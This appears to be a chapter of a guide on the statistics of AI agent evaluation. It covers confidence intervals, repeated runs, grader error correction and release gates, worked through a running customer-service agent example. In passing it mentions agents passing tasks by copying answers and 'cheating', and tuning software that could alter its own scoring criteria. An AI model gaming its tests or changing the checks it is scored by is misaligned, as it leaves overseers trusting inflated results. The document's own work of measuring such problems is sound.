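Less obvious errors persist in larger samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of systems whose true pass rates they knew, and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks it did so less often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every sample size.

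The exact method guarantees that the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. As a result, the interval is usually a little wider than necessary. The extra width is reasonable for a danger gate, where an interval that is too narrow could let a dangerous system through.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible pass rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the updated distribution after s passes and f failures is the beta distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the prior, this interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, which is how people often misinterpret a confidence interval.

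Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say how large a sample must be for the simple formula to be safe, though in their paper's full title they warn against using it with fewer than "a few hundred" data points. There is little reason to look for a cut-off, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code and works about as well in large samples as in small ones. Bayesian models are more useful in complicated cases, such as small tests made up of related tasks.

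### These tasks, or all tasks like them

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that a pass rate can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular tasks in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks.

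Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have the same point estimate but different uncertainty. If an agent always gets the same result on the same task, running each task once determines its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy remains uncertain because another set of tasks might have been easier or harder.

A release decision needs generalized accuracy, because customers will not send the same 200 requests. Benchmark accuracy can be enough for a narrower question, such as whether a new version is worse on a fixed regression suite. The choice between the two measures can change a conclusion. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

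According to the same summary, the simple average with its usual standard error gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The Wilson intervals for the customer-service agent therefore apply to the wider population of tasks.

However, that population includes only the kinds of tasks that the sample fairly represents. If the company's staff made up the 200 tasks, the interval describes tasks that the staff would think of, and customers may bring very different ones. No formula can correct for this difference, but the company can avoid it by drawing the tasks at random from real customer requests, at least until customers start asking for other things.

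Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate statistical model, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. On 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about, for example, how difficulty varies across questions, but evaluators can partly check these against the data.

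The model also separates two kinds of variation that an average does not show. A group of AI models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin questions, the AI models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more between questions. More repeats would therefore improve the estimate for Formal Fallacies more than the estimate for Penguins in a Table.

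### Why 200 tasks run five times are not 1,000 runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula behind this. An agent has some true pass rate on each task. Let V be the variance of those rates across tasks, and let W be the average variance between runs of the same task. If evaluators run n tasks K times each, the variance of the overall pass rate is:

(V + W/K) ÷ n

Adding tasks reduces both parts, while adding runs reduces only W, because rerunning the same tasks doesn't correct for having sampled unusually easy ones.

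How much repeats help therefore depends on the share of total variance that lies between tasks, V ÷ (V + W). Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, report values of roughly 0.70 to 0.77 for the models they tested. If the share is 0.75 and an agent passes 90% of runs, its pass rate would have these margins of error.

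| Test | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 2.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 200 tasks, five runs each | 1.9 points | ±3.7 points |
| 1,000 different tasks, one run each | 0.9 points | ±1.9 points |

The 1,000 runs in the second row give only as much precision as 250 independent runs. In general, running n tasks K times each gives as much precision as nK ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Even with unlimited runs of the same 200 tasks, the margin would be ±3.6 points.

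Repeated runs help more when each task's outcome is less predictable. In Miller's example, the true pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the intraclass correlation is one third. Two runs per task then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Under those conditions, running 200 tasks five times each gives about the same precision as 429 independent runs.

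To compute the interval correctly, evaluators average the runs of each task and treat each average as one observation. *scBench* (2026), a test of biological data analysis, does this with 394 tasks and three runs of each. Every task contributes 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the interval depends on how those 394 numbers vary. Entering all 1,182 verdicts into the Wilson formula would make the interval too narrow.

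For benchmark accuracy, V drops out because the tasks are fixed, and the 1,000 runs in the table would give a margin of only ±0.9 points. A company that used that margin in a release decision would overstate its precision by a factor of about four.

The company in the running example ran each task once, so it can't separate V from W. It doesn't need to for generalized accuracy, because the spread of single results across tasks already includes both.

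### Tasks that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. But test writers often produce related tasks, such as several questions about one text or five versions of one customer complaint. An agent that misunderstands the complaint may fail all five.

Clustered standard errors account for correlation between results in the same group. For each pair of tasks in a group, evaluators subtract the overall pass rate from each result and multiply the two differences. The product is positive if the tasks had the same result and negative if they differed. Evaluators add up these products, counting each pair twice, divide the total by n², and add this to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of that sum is the clustered standard error. If results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction makes little difference.

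Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised it by only 10%.

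Suppose the company wrote its 200 tasks as 40 situations with five versions each, and the results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The tasks then give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin of error for a 90% pass rate widens from ±4.2 points to ±7.2. The company has to estimate the correlation from its data, because it can be small. In *Humanity's First Exam*, failures within a family of four similar questions were almost independent.

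Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at all sample sizes.

METR accounts for groups of related tasks by resampling its data. Its time-horizon suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this many times and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. This method suits measures like the time horizon, whose uncertainty has no simple formula.

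METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of the choice of statistical model. When it excluded the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that change came from the five tasks of one research benchmark. METR found no sign of anything improper in those scores, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks. A few long tasks have a large influence on the estimate for a model near the top of the suite's difficulty range.

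### How much scores vary between repeats

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the largest study of run-to-run variation, tested three open-weight models, each in two agent harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

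The gap between a configuration's best and worst score was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A developer who tested once could have reported any score in that range. The standard deviation, the typical distance of one score from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. (The gap between best and worst depends on the number of repeats. With ten, it is usually about three standard deviations.)

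Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (the words and word fragments it writes one at a time). Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

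Both runs were at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause differences. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the normal settings. Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluators measure. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because variation between runs can turn into variation between tasks, which repeating the runs can't reduce. A company should test its agent at the temperature its customers will get.

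Scores can vary far more on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, reset the software to the same state before each run, yet one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many repeats of the whole benchmark each system needs for a fair comparison. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7 × (σ/d)² repeats per system, where σ is the standard deviation between repeats. With their median σ of 1.5, each system needs 36 repeats to detect a 1-point difference, nine for a 2-point difference and one for a 10-point difference.

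These figures apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. DeepSWE-preview's score of 31.4% had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between repeats, but as an estimate of accuracy on new tasks of the same kind, a single score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A team that repeats a benchmark until the average score stabilizes has measured the model's benchmark accuracy well but may know much less about its generalized accuracy.

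When two versions of a system attempt the same tasks, evaluators should compare them task by task. Suppose the agent's old version passes 168 of the 180 tasks and the new one passes 160, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. If evaluators treat the results as separate samples, the margin of error is ±5.9 points and the drop could be due to chance. But suppose the versions got different results on only 12 tasks, with only the old version passing ten of them and only the new version passing the other two. The margin for the paired comparison is ±3.7 points, so the drop is statistically significant. Pairing helps because both versions tend to find the same tasks hard, and comparing them task by task removes that shared variation.

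Some uncertainty remains however many tasks there are. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how well each one's ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete agents, each a model in a fixed agent harness, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models do better in one harness and some in another. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the model-only scores by at most 0.097.

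A company that ships one agent in one harness can largely ignore how the pass rate would change with a different harness, since its customers will get the same combination. A developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities needs to account for that change, because other people may run the model in a harness where it performs better.

### When no run fails

Suppose the company checks whether the agent ever reveals one customer's address to another, and the agent doesn't do so in any of 100 runs. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

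If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When all n runs pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut that medical statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs with no failures, the upper bound is 3.0%. Solving the formula for n gives the number of failure-free runs needed to show that failures are rarer than a chosen rate.

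| To show a failure rate below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to design job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. A question is useful only if the assistant rarely passes it alone, so they run the assistant on each question beforehand. They note that five runs without a pass, a common number in early design work, show only that the assistant's pass rate is below 45%.

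One failure in 299 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% with one failure would take 473 runs. Products with many users need more runs because even a low failure rate produces frequent failures. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day and fails in 0.1% of them fails ten times a day, and showing that its failure rate is no higher than that would take almost 3,000 runs without a failure.

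The bound holds only if the test runs are independent and resemble actual use. If the company runs 60 tasks five times each without a failure, it has 300 clean runs, which would give a bound of 1%. But if the agent always fails certain kinds of request and never fails others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 4.9%, the same as for 60 runs. The bound doesn't apply at all to attackers, who search for requests that cause a failure instead of sending typical ones.

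METR reaches a similar figure. It estimates that it would need about 300 tasks in each range of lengths to measure the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Its whole suite has about 230. The tasks would also have to be highly diverse and realistic, or the test could miss the kind of task that the model fails in practice.

METR says the share of wrong labels, meaning tasks whose scoring gives the wrong verdict, would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of tasks rejected correct work, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate that no model could reach 99% on tasks of any length. Tasks that accept bad work are worse for a safety test, because they can produce any number of clean runs.

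### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Graders also make mistakes on sound tasks, especially when the grader is an AI model. A grader's sensitivity is the share of good runs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails.

Suppose that 88% of an agent's runs are good, and that its grader accepts 99% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. The sensitivity is 0.99 and the specificity 0.70. The observed pass rate will be, on average:

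0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.907

The agent appears to pass 90.7% of runs, so it clears a 90% gate that it should have failed. More runs would only bring the observed rate closer to 90.7%.

If evaluators know the two rates, they can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected pass rate is (0.907 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.99 + 0.70 − 1), or 88%. Rogan and Gladen derived the formula in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect disease tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which means the grader does better than chance.

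With this grader, the observed pass rate is too high for any agent whose true rate is below 96.8% and too low for any agent above that. For example, an agent with a true rate of 99% would appear to pass 98.3% of its runs. The grader therefore makes the difference between a mediocre agent and an excellent one look smaller than it is.

Evaluators rarely know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, so they have to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have also judged. That adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate θ as:

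(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here q₁ and q₀ are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad runs in the calibration set. The first term is the ordinary uncertainty of the observed rate p, and the other two come from the calibration. Dividing by the square of (q₀ + q₁ − 1) magnifies all three, so a poor grader makes the corrected result very uncertain.

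Suppose the company has people judge 100 good and 100 bad runs from earlier tests, and finds that the grader accepted 99 of the good ones and 30 of the bad. Correcting for these errors lowers the customer-service agent's pass rate from 93.3% to 91.8%. With a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval is 84.9% to 98.5%, nearly twice as wide as the Wilson interval for the uncorrected rate. It is wider because it also includes the uncertainty in the grader's estimated error rates.

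The formula also shows where human judgments are most useful. For an agent that passes most of its runs, θ² is far larger than (1 − θ)², so the sensitivity matters more than the specificity. The company would get a narrower interval from the same 200 judgments if it used about 140 on good runs and 60 on bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the first estimates to allocate the rest.

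A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, combines many AI verdicts with a small number of human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic version, in which evaluators take the pass rate according to the AI grader and subtract the grader's average error on a random sample that people have also judged. This method does not involve estimating sensitivity or specificity.

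Suppose people judge another 100 of the agent's runs, chosen at random, and find that the grader wrongly passed four and wrongly failed one. The grader's pass rate for that sample is 3 points too high, so the corrected rate is 93.3% − 3.0%, or 90.3%, with a 95% margin of ±5.7 points. The 100 human verdicts alone would have given about ±5.8, so the 180 AI verdicts barely narrow the margin. With 2,000 AI verdicts it would fall to ±4.5, and with an unlimited number to ±4.3. The method is therefore worth using when AI grading is cheap, the grader is fairly accurate and there are many more runs than people can judge.

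*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists more than half a dozen papers from 2025 and 2026 on methods that combine AI and human verdicts. It also describes a refinement that adjusts how much weight the AI verdicts get, so that a poor AI grader does less harm. Most of these methods require evaluators to choose the human-judged runs without looking at earlier results. The paper relaxes that requirement for ranking models, where evaluators may want to have people judge the closest comparisons.

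The two corrections depend on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, requires the human-judged runs to be a random sample of the kind of runs under test. If they contain a larger share of bad runs, the grader's average error on them won't match its average error on the test runs. Lee and colleagues' method works even if the mix of good and bad runs differs between the two sets, which is why the company could use 100 of each. But it requires the grader to be as accurate on the new runs as on the human-judged ones.

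That may not hold when the agent changes. A better agent tends to make subtler mistakes, so a grader that caught 70% of the old agent's bad runs may catch far fewer of the new one's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using one calibration for several models, because the grader's error rates can differ between them. It also finds that small calibration sets can make the corrected estimates unstable. A company that replaces the model inside its agent should have people judge a fresh sample of runs before it corrects the new pass rate.

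## Setting and applying a release gate

The customer-service agent's 200 runs produced pass rates of 84.0%, 90.3%, 90.6% and 93.3%, each under a defensible rule. A company that chooses the rule after the test will be tempted to pick one that lets it ship. To avoid that, it has to choose the rule and write it down before the first run.

### Writing down the gate

For the customer-service agent, the steps might look like this:

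1. Name the need and the harm. Customers should get the refunds they are owed, and nobody should get someone else's.
2. Choose the measure. The company will run the agent once on each task and compute the pass rate. A run passes if the right refund is in the database and the agent verified the customer's identity first.
3. Fix the threshold and the denominator rule. At least 90% of runs must pass. Timeouts and copied answers count as failures, and a task gets up to two reruns if the test equipment broke.
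4. Set the minimum coverage. If fewer than 97% of planned runs end with a verdict, there is no decision yet.
5. Size the test, so that an agent that is good enough will probably clear the gate.
6. Run the test on the version that customers will get.
7. Decide by the rule. Anyone who overrides the result has to sign for it and give a reason.
8. Record the version, the raw counts, the exclusions and the decision.

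The threshold needs a justification from outside the test. Suppose the agent will handle 10,000 conversations a day, and the company has enough staff to take over 1,000 that go wrong. Then the company needs a pass rate of at least 90%. A team that picks 90% because it is a round number can't judge whether 89% would have been fine.

The 97% in the fourth step is the worst-case minimum of 96.4% calculated earlier, rounded up.

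For the last step, Rasa, which sells software for building AI agents, provides a one-page template in its guide *AI agent release criteria*. The template covers the versions and counts, who can pause the release, what signal would make them do so, and what evidence the next decision needs. It also allows for a limited pilot between holding a release and expanding it.

### Gating on the pass rate or on its lower bound

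The simplest gate compares the observed pass rate with the threshold. A stricter one compares the lower end of a confidence interval with the threshold, so the agent has to do well enough that a true rate below the threshold is unlikely. With a 90% threshold, 200 tasks and a one-sided 95% Wilson interval, which allows a 5% risk of error on the low side only, the agent needs 187 passes instead of 180.

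The table gives the chance that an agent clears each gate on 200 independent tasks.

| True pass rate | Observed rate at least 90% (180 passes) | Lower bound above 90% (187 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 22.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 5.7% |
| 93% | 95.8% | 46.1% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 87.0% |

The first gate lets an 88% agent through more than one time in five. The second almost never does, but it blocks a 93% agent more often than not. (The 5.7% is a little over the intended 5% because the Wilson interval is approximate.)

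Only a larger test reduces both errors. The International Network's guide recommends a power analysis, a calculation of how large a test has to be to detect the difference that matters. For a threshold p₀ and a true pass rate p₁, the number of runs is approximately:

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of clearing an agent that is exactly at the threshold, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of clearing one whose true rate is p₁. With a threshold of 90% and a true rate of 93%, the numerator is 0.4935 + 0.2147 = 0.7082. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives 557, so the company needs roughly 560 runs. The agent clears the gate if it passes at least 516 of the 560, or 92.1%.

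The number of runs needed depends heavily on how far the agent is above the threshold. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% needs about 180 runs, while one at 91% needs about 5,400. A company whose agent is barely above the threshold can't show this at a reasonable cost. It can improve the agent, accept weaker evidence, or reconsider the threshold. If it changes the threshold, it should use the new one in the next test.

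The 560 runs also have to be independent. If the company runs each task three times and 75% of the variance lies between tasks, it needs about 470 tasks and 1,400 runs for the same precision. Writing 470 good tasks is expensive, which is one argument for a limited pilot, in which real customers supply new tasks and staff check the results.

Which gate to use depends on how much harm would come from releasing an inadequate agent or delaying a good one. At 10,000 conversations a day, releasing an agent that passes 88% when the company needs 90% means 200 extra failures a day. Delay can do just as much harm. If the version in service passes 84% of conversations and a 93% version is ready, each day of waiting means 900 failures that the new version would have avoided.

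The company can compare these costs with the probability that the agent's true pass rate is below the threshold. If it considered every pass rate equally likely before testing, then 168 passes in 180 runs imply a 7.7% chance that the true rate is under 90%. Releasing then has the lower expected cost unless a wrong release costs more than 12 times as much as a wrong delay. Requiring the 95% lower bound to meet the threshold amounts to assuming that a wrong release costs about 19 times as much. That ratio seems reasonable for an agent that moves money but excessive for one that suggests recipes.

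When a danger gate sets a ceiling, the cautious choice is to compare the upper end of the interval with that ceiling. A small test gives a wide interval, which makes this gate harder to clear too.

### No worse than the current version

An absolute threshold can block an improvement. If the current version has a true pass rate of 84% and the new version has one of 88%, a 90% gate keeps customers on the worse version. Many teams therefore ask whether the new version is at least as good as the current one.

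Both versions should attempt the same tasks. To compare the results, Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for specifying and testing company agents, recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions differ. Let a be the number of tasks that only the new version passes, and b the number that only the old version passes. The test statistic is:

(|a − b| − 1)² ÷ (a + b)

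A value above 3.84 means the difference is significant at the 5% level. In the earlier example, the old version passed 168 of 180 tasks and the new version passed 160, with a equal to 2 and b equal to 10. The statistic is 49 ÷ 12, or 4.08, so the gate blocks the new version. With so few differing tasks, Song advises using the exact binomial version of the test, which gives a p-value of 0.039 and the same decision.

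Suppose another version passes 165 of the tasks, with a = 4 and b = 7. The statistic is only 0.36, so a gate that blocks significant regressions would let this version through, even though the test has not shown that it is as good as the old one. With 11 differing tasks, the split would have to be at least 10 to 1 for the difference to be significant. A team can also make such a gate easier to clear by running fewer tasks.

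The company can fix this by setting a margin in advance, which is the largest loss it would accept, say 3 percentage points, and requiring evidence that the real loss is smaller. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The second version's observed loss is 1.7 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 4.7 points, so it fails with a margin of 3 points but would pass with a margin of 5.

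This reverses the incentive, because a small test now makes the gate harder to pass. If the two versions have the same true pass rate but get different results on about 6% of tasks, the company needs roughly 410 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under 3 points. For the same chance of showing that it is under 1 point, the company needs about 3,700.

Small losses can also add up. If the tests are large enough, five releases in a row could each lose 2 points and still satisfy a 3-point margin, while the true pass rate falls from 93% to 83%. It is safer to combine the margin with an absolute floor, or to compare each new version with the best earlier one. An agent's first release has no earlier version, so the natural comparison is with whatever customers use now, often a person on the phone.

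### Failures that block a release on their own

In Rasa's guide, a fictional travel assistant completes 45 of 50 tasks. Two of the five failures are booking-service timeouts, two are answers that cite the wrong policy, and in one the assistant never established who the customer was. All five lower the pass rate equally, but the last could expose private information, so it calls for a different decision than the timeouts.

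Song applies a separate rule to failures of this kind. For safety rules, limits on authority and rules about when the agent must decline to decide, pass^k (here the share of cases in which all k runs pass) must be 100%, with k between 3 and 5. Ordinary quality rules have a lower threshold, for example 95%. If the grader can't reach a conclusion, the run counts as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule it is excluded from the denominator and reported separately.

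Song illustrates the rule with an invented example. An agent that approves product reviews sends angry ones to a person too readily, so someone edits its instructions. The overall pass^5 on 200 cases rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. But the new version also approves three reviews that contain personal data, so the gate blocks it despite the higher average.

An agent could satisfy any such rule by passing every request to a person. Song therefore limits avoidable refusals and escalations as well.

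Small tests can miss such failures. Song's example uses 20 cases to test the handling of personal data, and passing all 20 is compatible with a breach rate of up to 13.9% on similar requests. Song still calls the safety thresholds absolute for small sets of cases. This makes sense as a rule for blocking a release, since one breach is enough to show a problem.

Large tests have the opposite problem. An agent with one critical failure per 1,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one in a test of 1,000, so the rule has to include the number of runs. Otherwise, teams that test more thoroughly will be blocked more often. A grader that wrongly reports a breach in 1% of clean runs will also do so at least once in 87% of tests with 200 clean runs, so a person should confirm each breach before it blocks a release.

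Requiring every task to pass is a poor way to gate ordinary quality. In its online course, Anthropic suggests a suite of 20 to 50 real tasks for checking changes to a coding agent's configuration, and says that a team may set a threshold below 100%. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, it passes all 50 in 36% of runs of the suite, so a 100% gate would block most harmless changes.

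### Deciding about the customer-service agent

Suppose the agent refunded the wrong person in one of its failed runs. The table shows the decision under each rule, both for the results as first graded and for the results the written gate requires, which include the audit's corrections and count timeouts as failures.

| Rule | As first graded (168 of 180) | Under the written gate (163 of 186) |
|---|---|---|
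| Observed pass rate at least 90% | 93.3%: release | 87.6%: block |
| Lower bound above 90% | 89.6%: block | 83.1%: block |
| Coverage at least 97% | 90%: no decision | 93%: no decision |
| No refund to the wrong person | Block | Block |

On the first set of results, the agent falls one pass short of the 169 out of 180 it needs to clear the lower-bound gate. The second set is much worse. Correcting for the cheating and the faulty tests left the agent just above 90%, as did counting the timeouts as failures, but making both corrections put it below 90%.

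Coverage is too low under either count, so the company would normally rerun the nine crashed tasks and regrade the five unreadable replies before deciding. Here that can't change the outcome, because even if all 14 passed, the agent would have 177 passes out of 200, or 88.5%. The company should block the release, fix the agent and test again.

### Trying again until it passes

The second test gives an agent whose true pass rate is below the gate another chance to clear it by luck. An agent with a true pass rate of 88% has a 22.7% chance of clearing a 90% gate on 200 tasks. If the company changes nothing and tests three times with new tasks, the chance that the agent clears the gate at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.2266)³, or 53.7%. After ten tests, it is 92%.

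Retrying on the same 200 tasks helps a mediocre agent less than retrying on new ones, because an unusually hard set stays hard. If 75% of the variance lies between tasks, the agent has roughly a 36% chance of passing within three tries. The lower-bound gate is much harder to pass by retrying. With new tasks each time, an agent with a true pass rate of 88% has only a 2.2% chance of passing it within three tries.

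A release gate should allow retesting after a real improvement. The record should include every completed test, because a pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. A company that expects to need several attempts can also make each one stricter. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing the agent to at most 5% over three attempts, it can allow each attempt a third of that 5%, which raises the requirement from 187 passes out of 200 to 190.

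It also matters who decides that an attempt didn't count. If a team sees 178 passes and then discards the attempt because the network was slow that morning, it is giving itself a second try. The rerun rule in the written gate should settle this, since it applies to individual tasks regardless of their results.

### Tuning on the test, and moving the threshold

A team can also raise its score by tailoring the agent to the test. Suppose the agent fails 24 of the 200 tasks. The developers read the failures and add instructions that fix eight of them, such as how to handle a gift card bought in another currency. The score rises from 88% to 92%, but customers with other problems notice no difference.

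Developers improve an agent by reading its failures, so they need tasks they can inspect. They usually keep two sets, one for development and a protected one that nobody on the product team sees until the release test. Song adds that when someone has to inspect a protected task to debug a change, that task moves to the regression suite and a new one replaces it. Without this rule, the protected set gradually becomes a second development set.

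Automatic tuning makes the separation more important. Software that rewrites an agent's instructions can try hundreds of versions and keep the one with the highest score. Some of that score is luck, as with the best of several retests. Song also forbids such software to change the criteria by which it is scored. Human teams under a deadline could use the same rule.

The company can still change a gate after writing it down in advance, which scientists call preregistration. Sometimes a change is right, for instance if the company learns that it can hire more staff to take over failed conversations. Rasa's guide treats moving a threshold after a failure as a new product decision that belongs in the record. The record then shows that the company first required 90%, got 87.6% and released at 85%. A dated copy of the original gate, kept by someone outside the product team, is enough to show that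 the threshold changed.

### Easy tasks and known gaps

Adding easy tasks to a test suite raises an agent's pass rate even if the agent hasn't changed. If an agent passes 176 of 200 tasks and its developers add 50 that it always passes, its pass rate goes from 88% to 90.4%. Teams often do this without intending to inflate the rate. They add a test for every bug they fix, and as the bugs stay fixed, the suite fills up with tasks that the agent passes.

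*When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) audits the records of Praxa, an AI agent that Creadore works on. In one example from September 2026, a report covered 139 test cases that check which tools the software makes available for a request, before it calls any model. Of these, 112 passed and 27 failed, a pass rate of 80.6%. The same report listed no gating failures, because the team had marked all 27 failures as known gaps and the gate exempted them.

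The average also hid a difference between old and new cases. All 63 old cases passed, but only 49 of the other 76 did (64.5%). If the team had added 131 cases as easy as the old ones, the overall pass rate would have reached 90% with the same 27 failures.

There is a good case for exemptions like these. Blocking a release doesn't fix a gap that the current version already has, and it holds up other improvements. If every failing test blocked a release, developers would also have a reason not to write tests for problems they can't solve yet. Even with the exemptions, the Praxa gate could be useful as a check for new failures. A failure in any case without an exemption would have tripped it, but there were none.

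The gate checked nothing more, so "zero gating failures" does not mean that the routing works. The gate also does not limit how many failures the team may exempt. Creadore and Woakz accept exemptions as engineering policy but want the exempted cases to stay visible in the denominator, as they did in Praxa's pass rate. Without those cases, the rate would have been 112 out of 112.

An exemption can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. Creadore and Woakz ran 13 small tests on Praxa's scoring code, and one confirmed that a case labeled as a known gap still counts as one after it starts passing, until someone removes the label. If the case then fails again, the gate would presumably ignore a real regression.

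A company that uses exemptions should therefore name each one before the test, give it an owner and an expiry date, and remove it as soon as the case passes. It should cap the number of exemptions and never exempt a critical failure. Rasa's guide is stricter about serious gaps, saying that a team may call a failed workflow out of scope only if the released product makes that workflow unavailable.

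For future tests, Creadore and Woakz propose choosing the final version before opening the protected tasks and reporting every planned run.

### Testing the version that users get

Praxa's test was also limited because it tested a path through the software from before version 2, while according to the project's documentation, ordinary chat already used version 2. A perfect score would therefore have been weak evidence of what users were getting.

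A release gate applies to a whole system, so Song recommends a release manifest that lists the exact versions of everything released together, including the model, instructions, tools and grading rubric. If the system in production doesn't match the manifest, it has not passed the gate. If a provider retires the model, the system needs a new release, even if the company hasn't changed its own code.

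Evaluators often send their tasks through a developer interface, which lets a program call a model directly. This is faster than typing into the product's website, but it can bypass safeguards and instructions that the website adds.

A dispute of this kind followed an election study in autumn 2026. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI services to questions voters commonly search for. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

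Anthropic responded in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The organisation replied that it had got similar results through the website.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. According to its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), every conversation on its consumer service, Claude.ai, starts with instructions on political neutrality, and questions about voting bring up a banner that directs people to a nonpartisan voter resource. Claude can also search the web if the user has search enabled, and in Anthropic's tests two of its models did so for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. A program that calls the model directly would normally have to supply its own instructions and turn on search. Without search, a model answers from its training data, so one would expect errors such as outdated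 voting rules.

The organisation's reply is the more important evidence because most voters use the website. If the error rates there are similar, the missing safeguards explain little. But the organisation's published summary doesn't give separate figures for the two interfaces, so readers can't check this.

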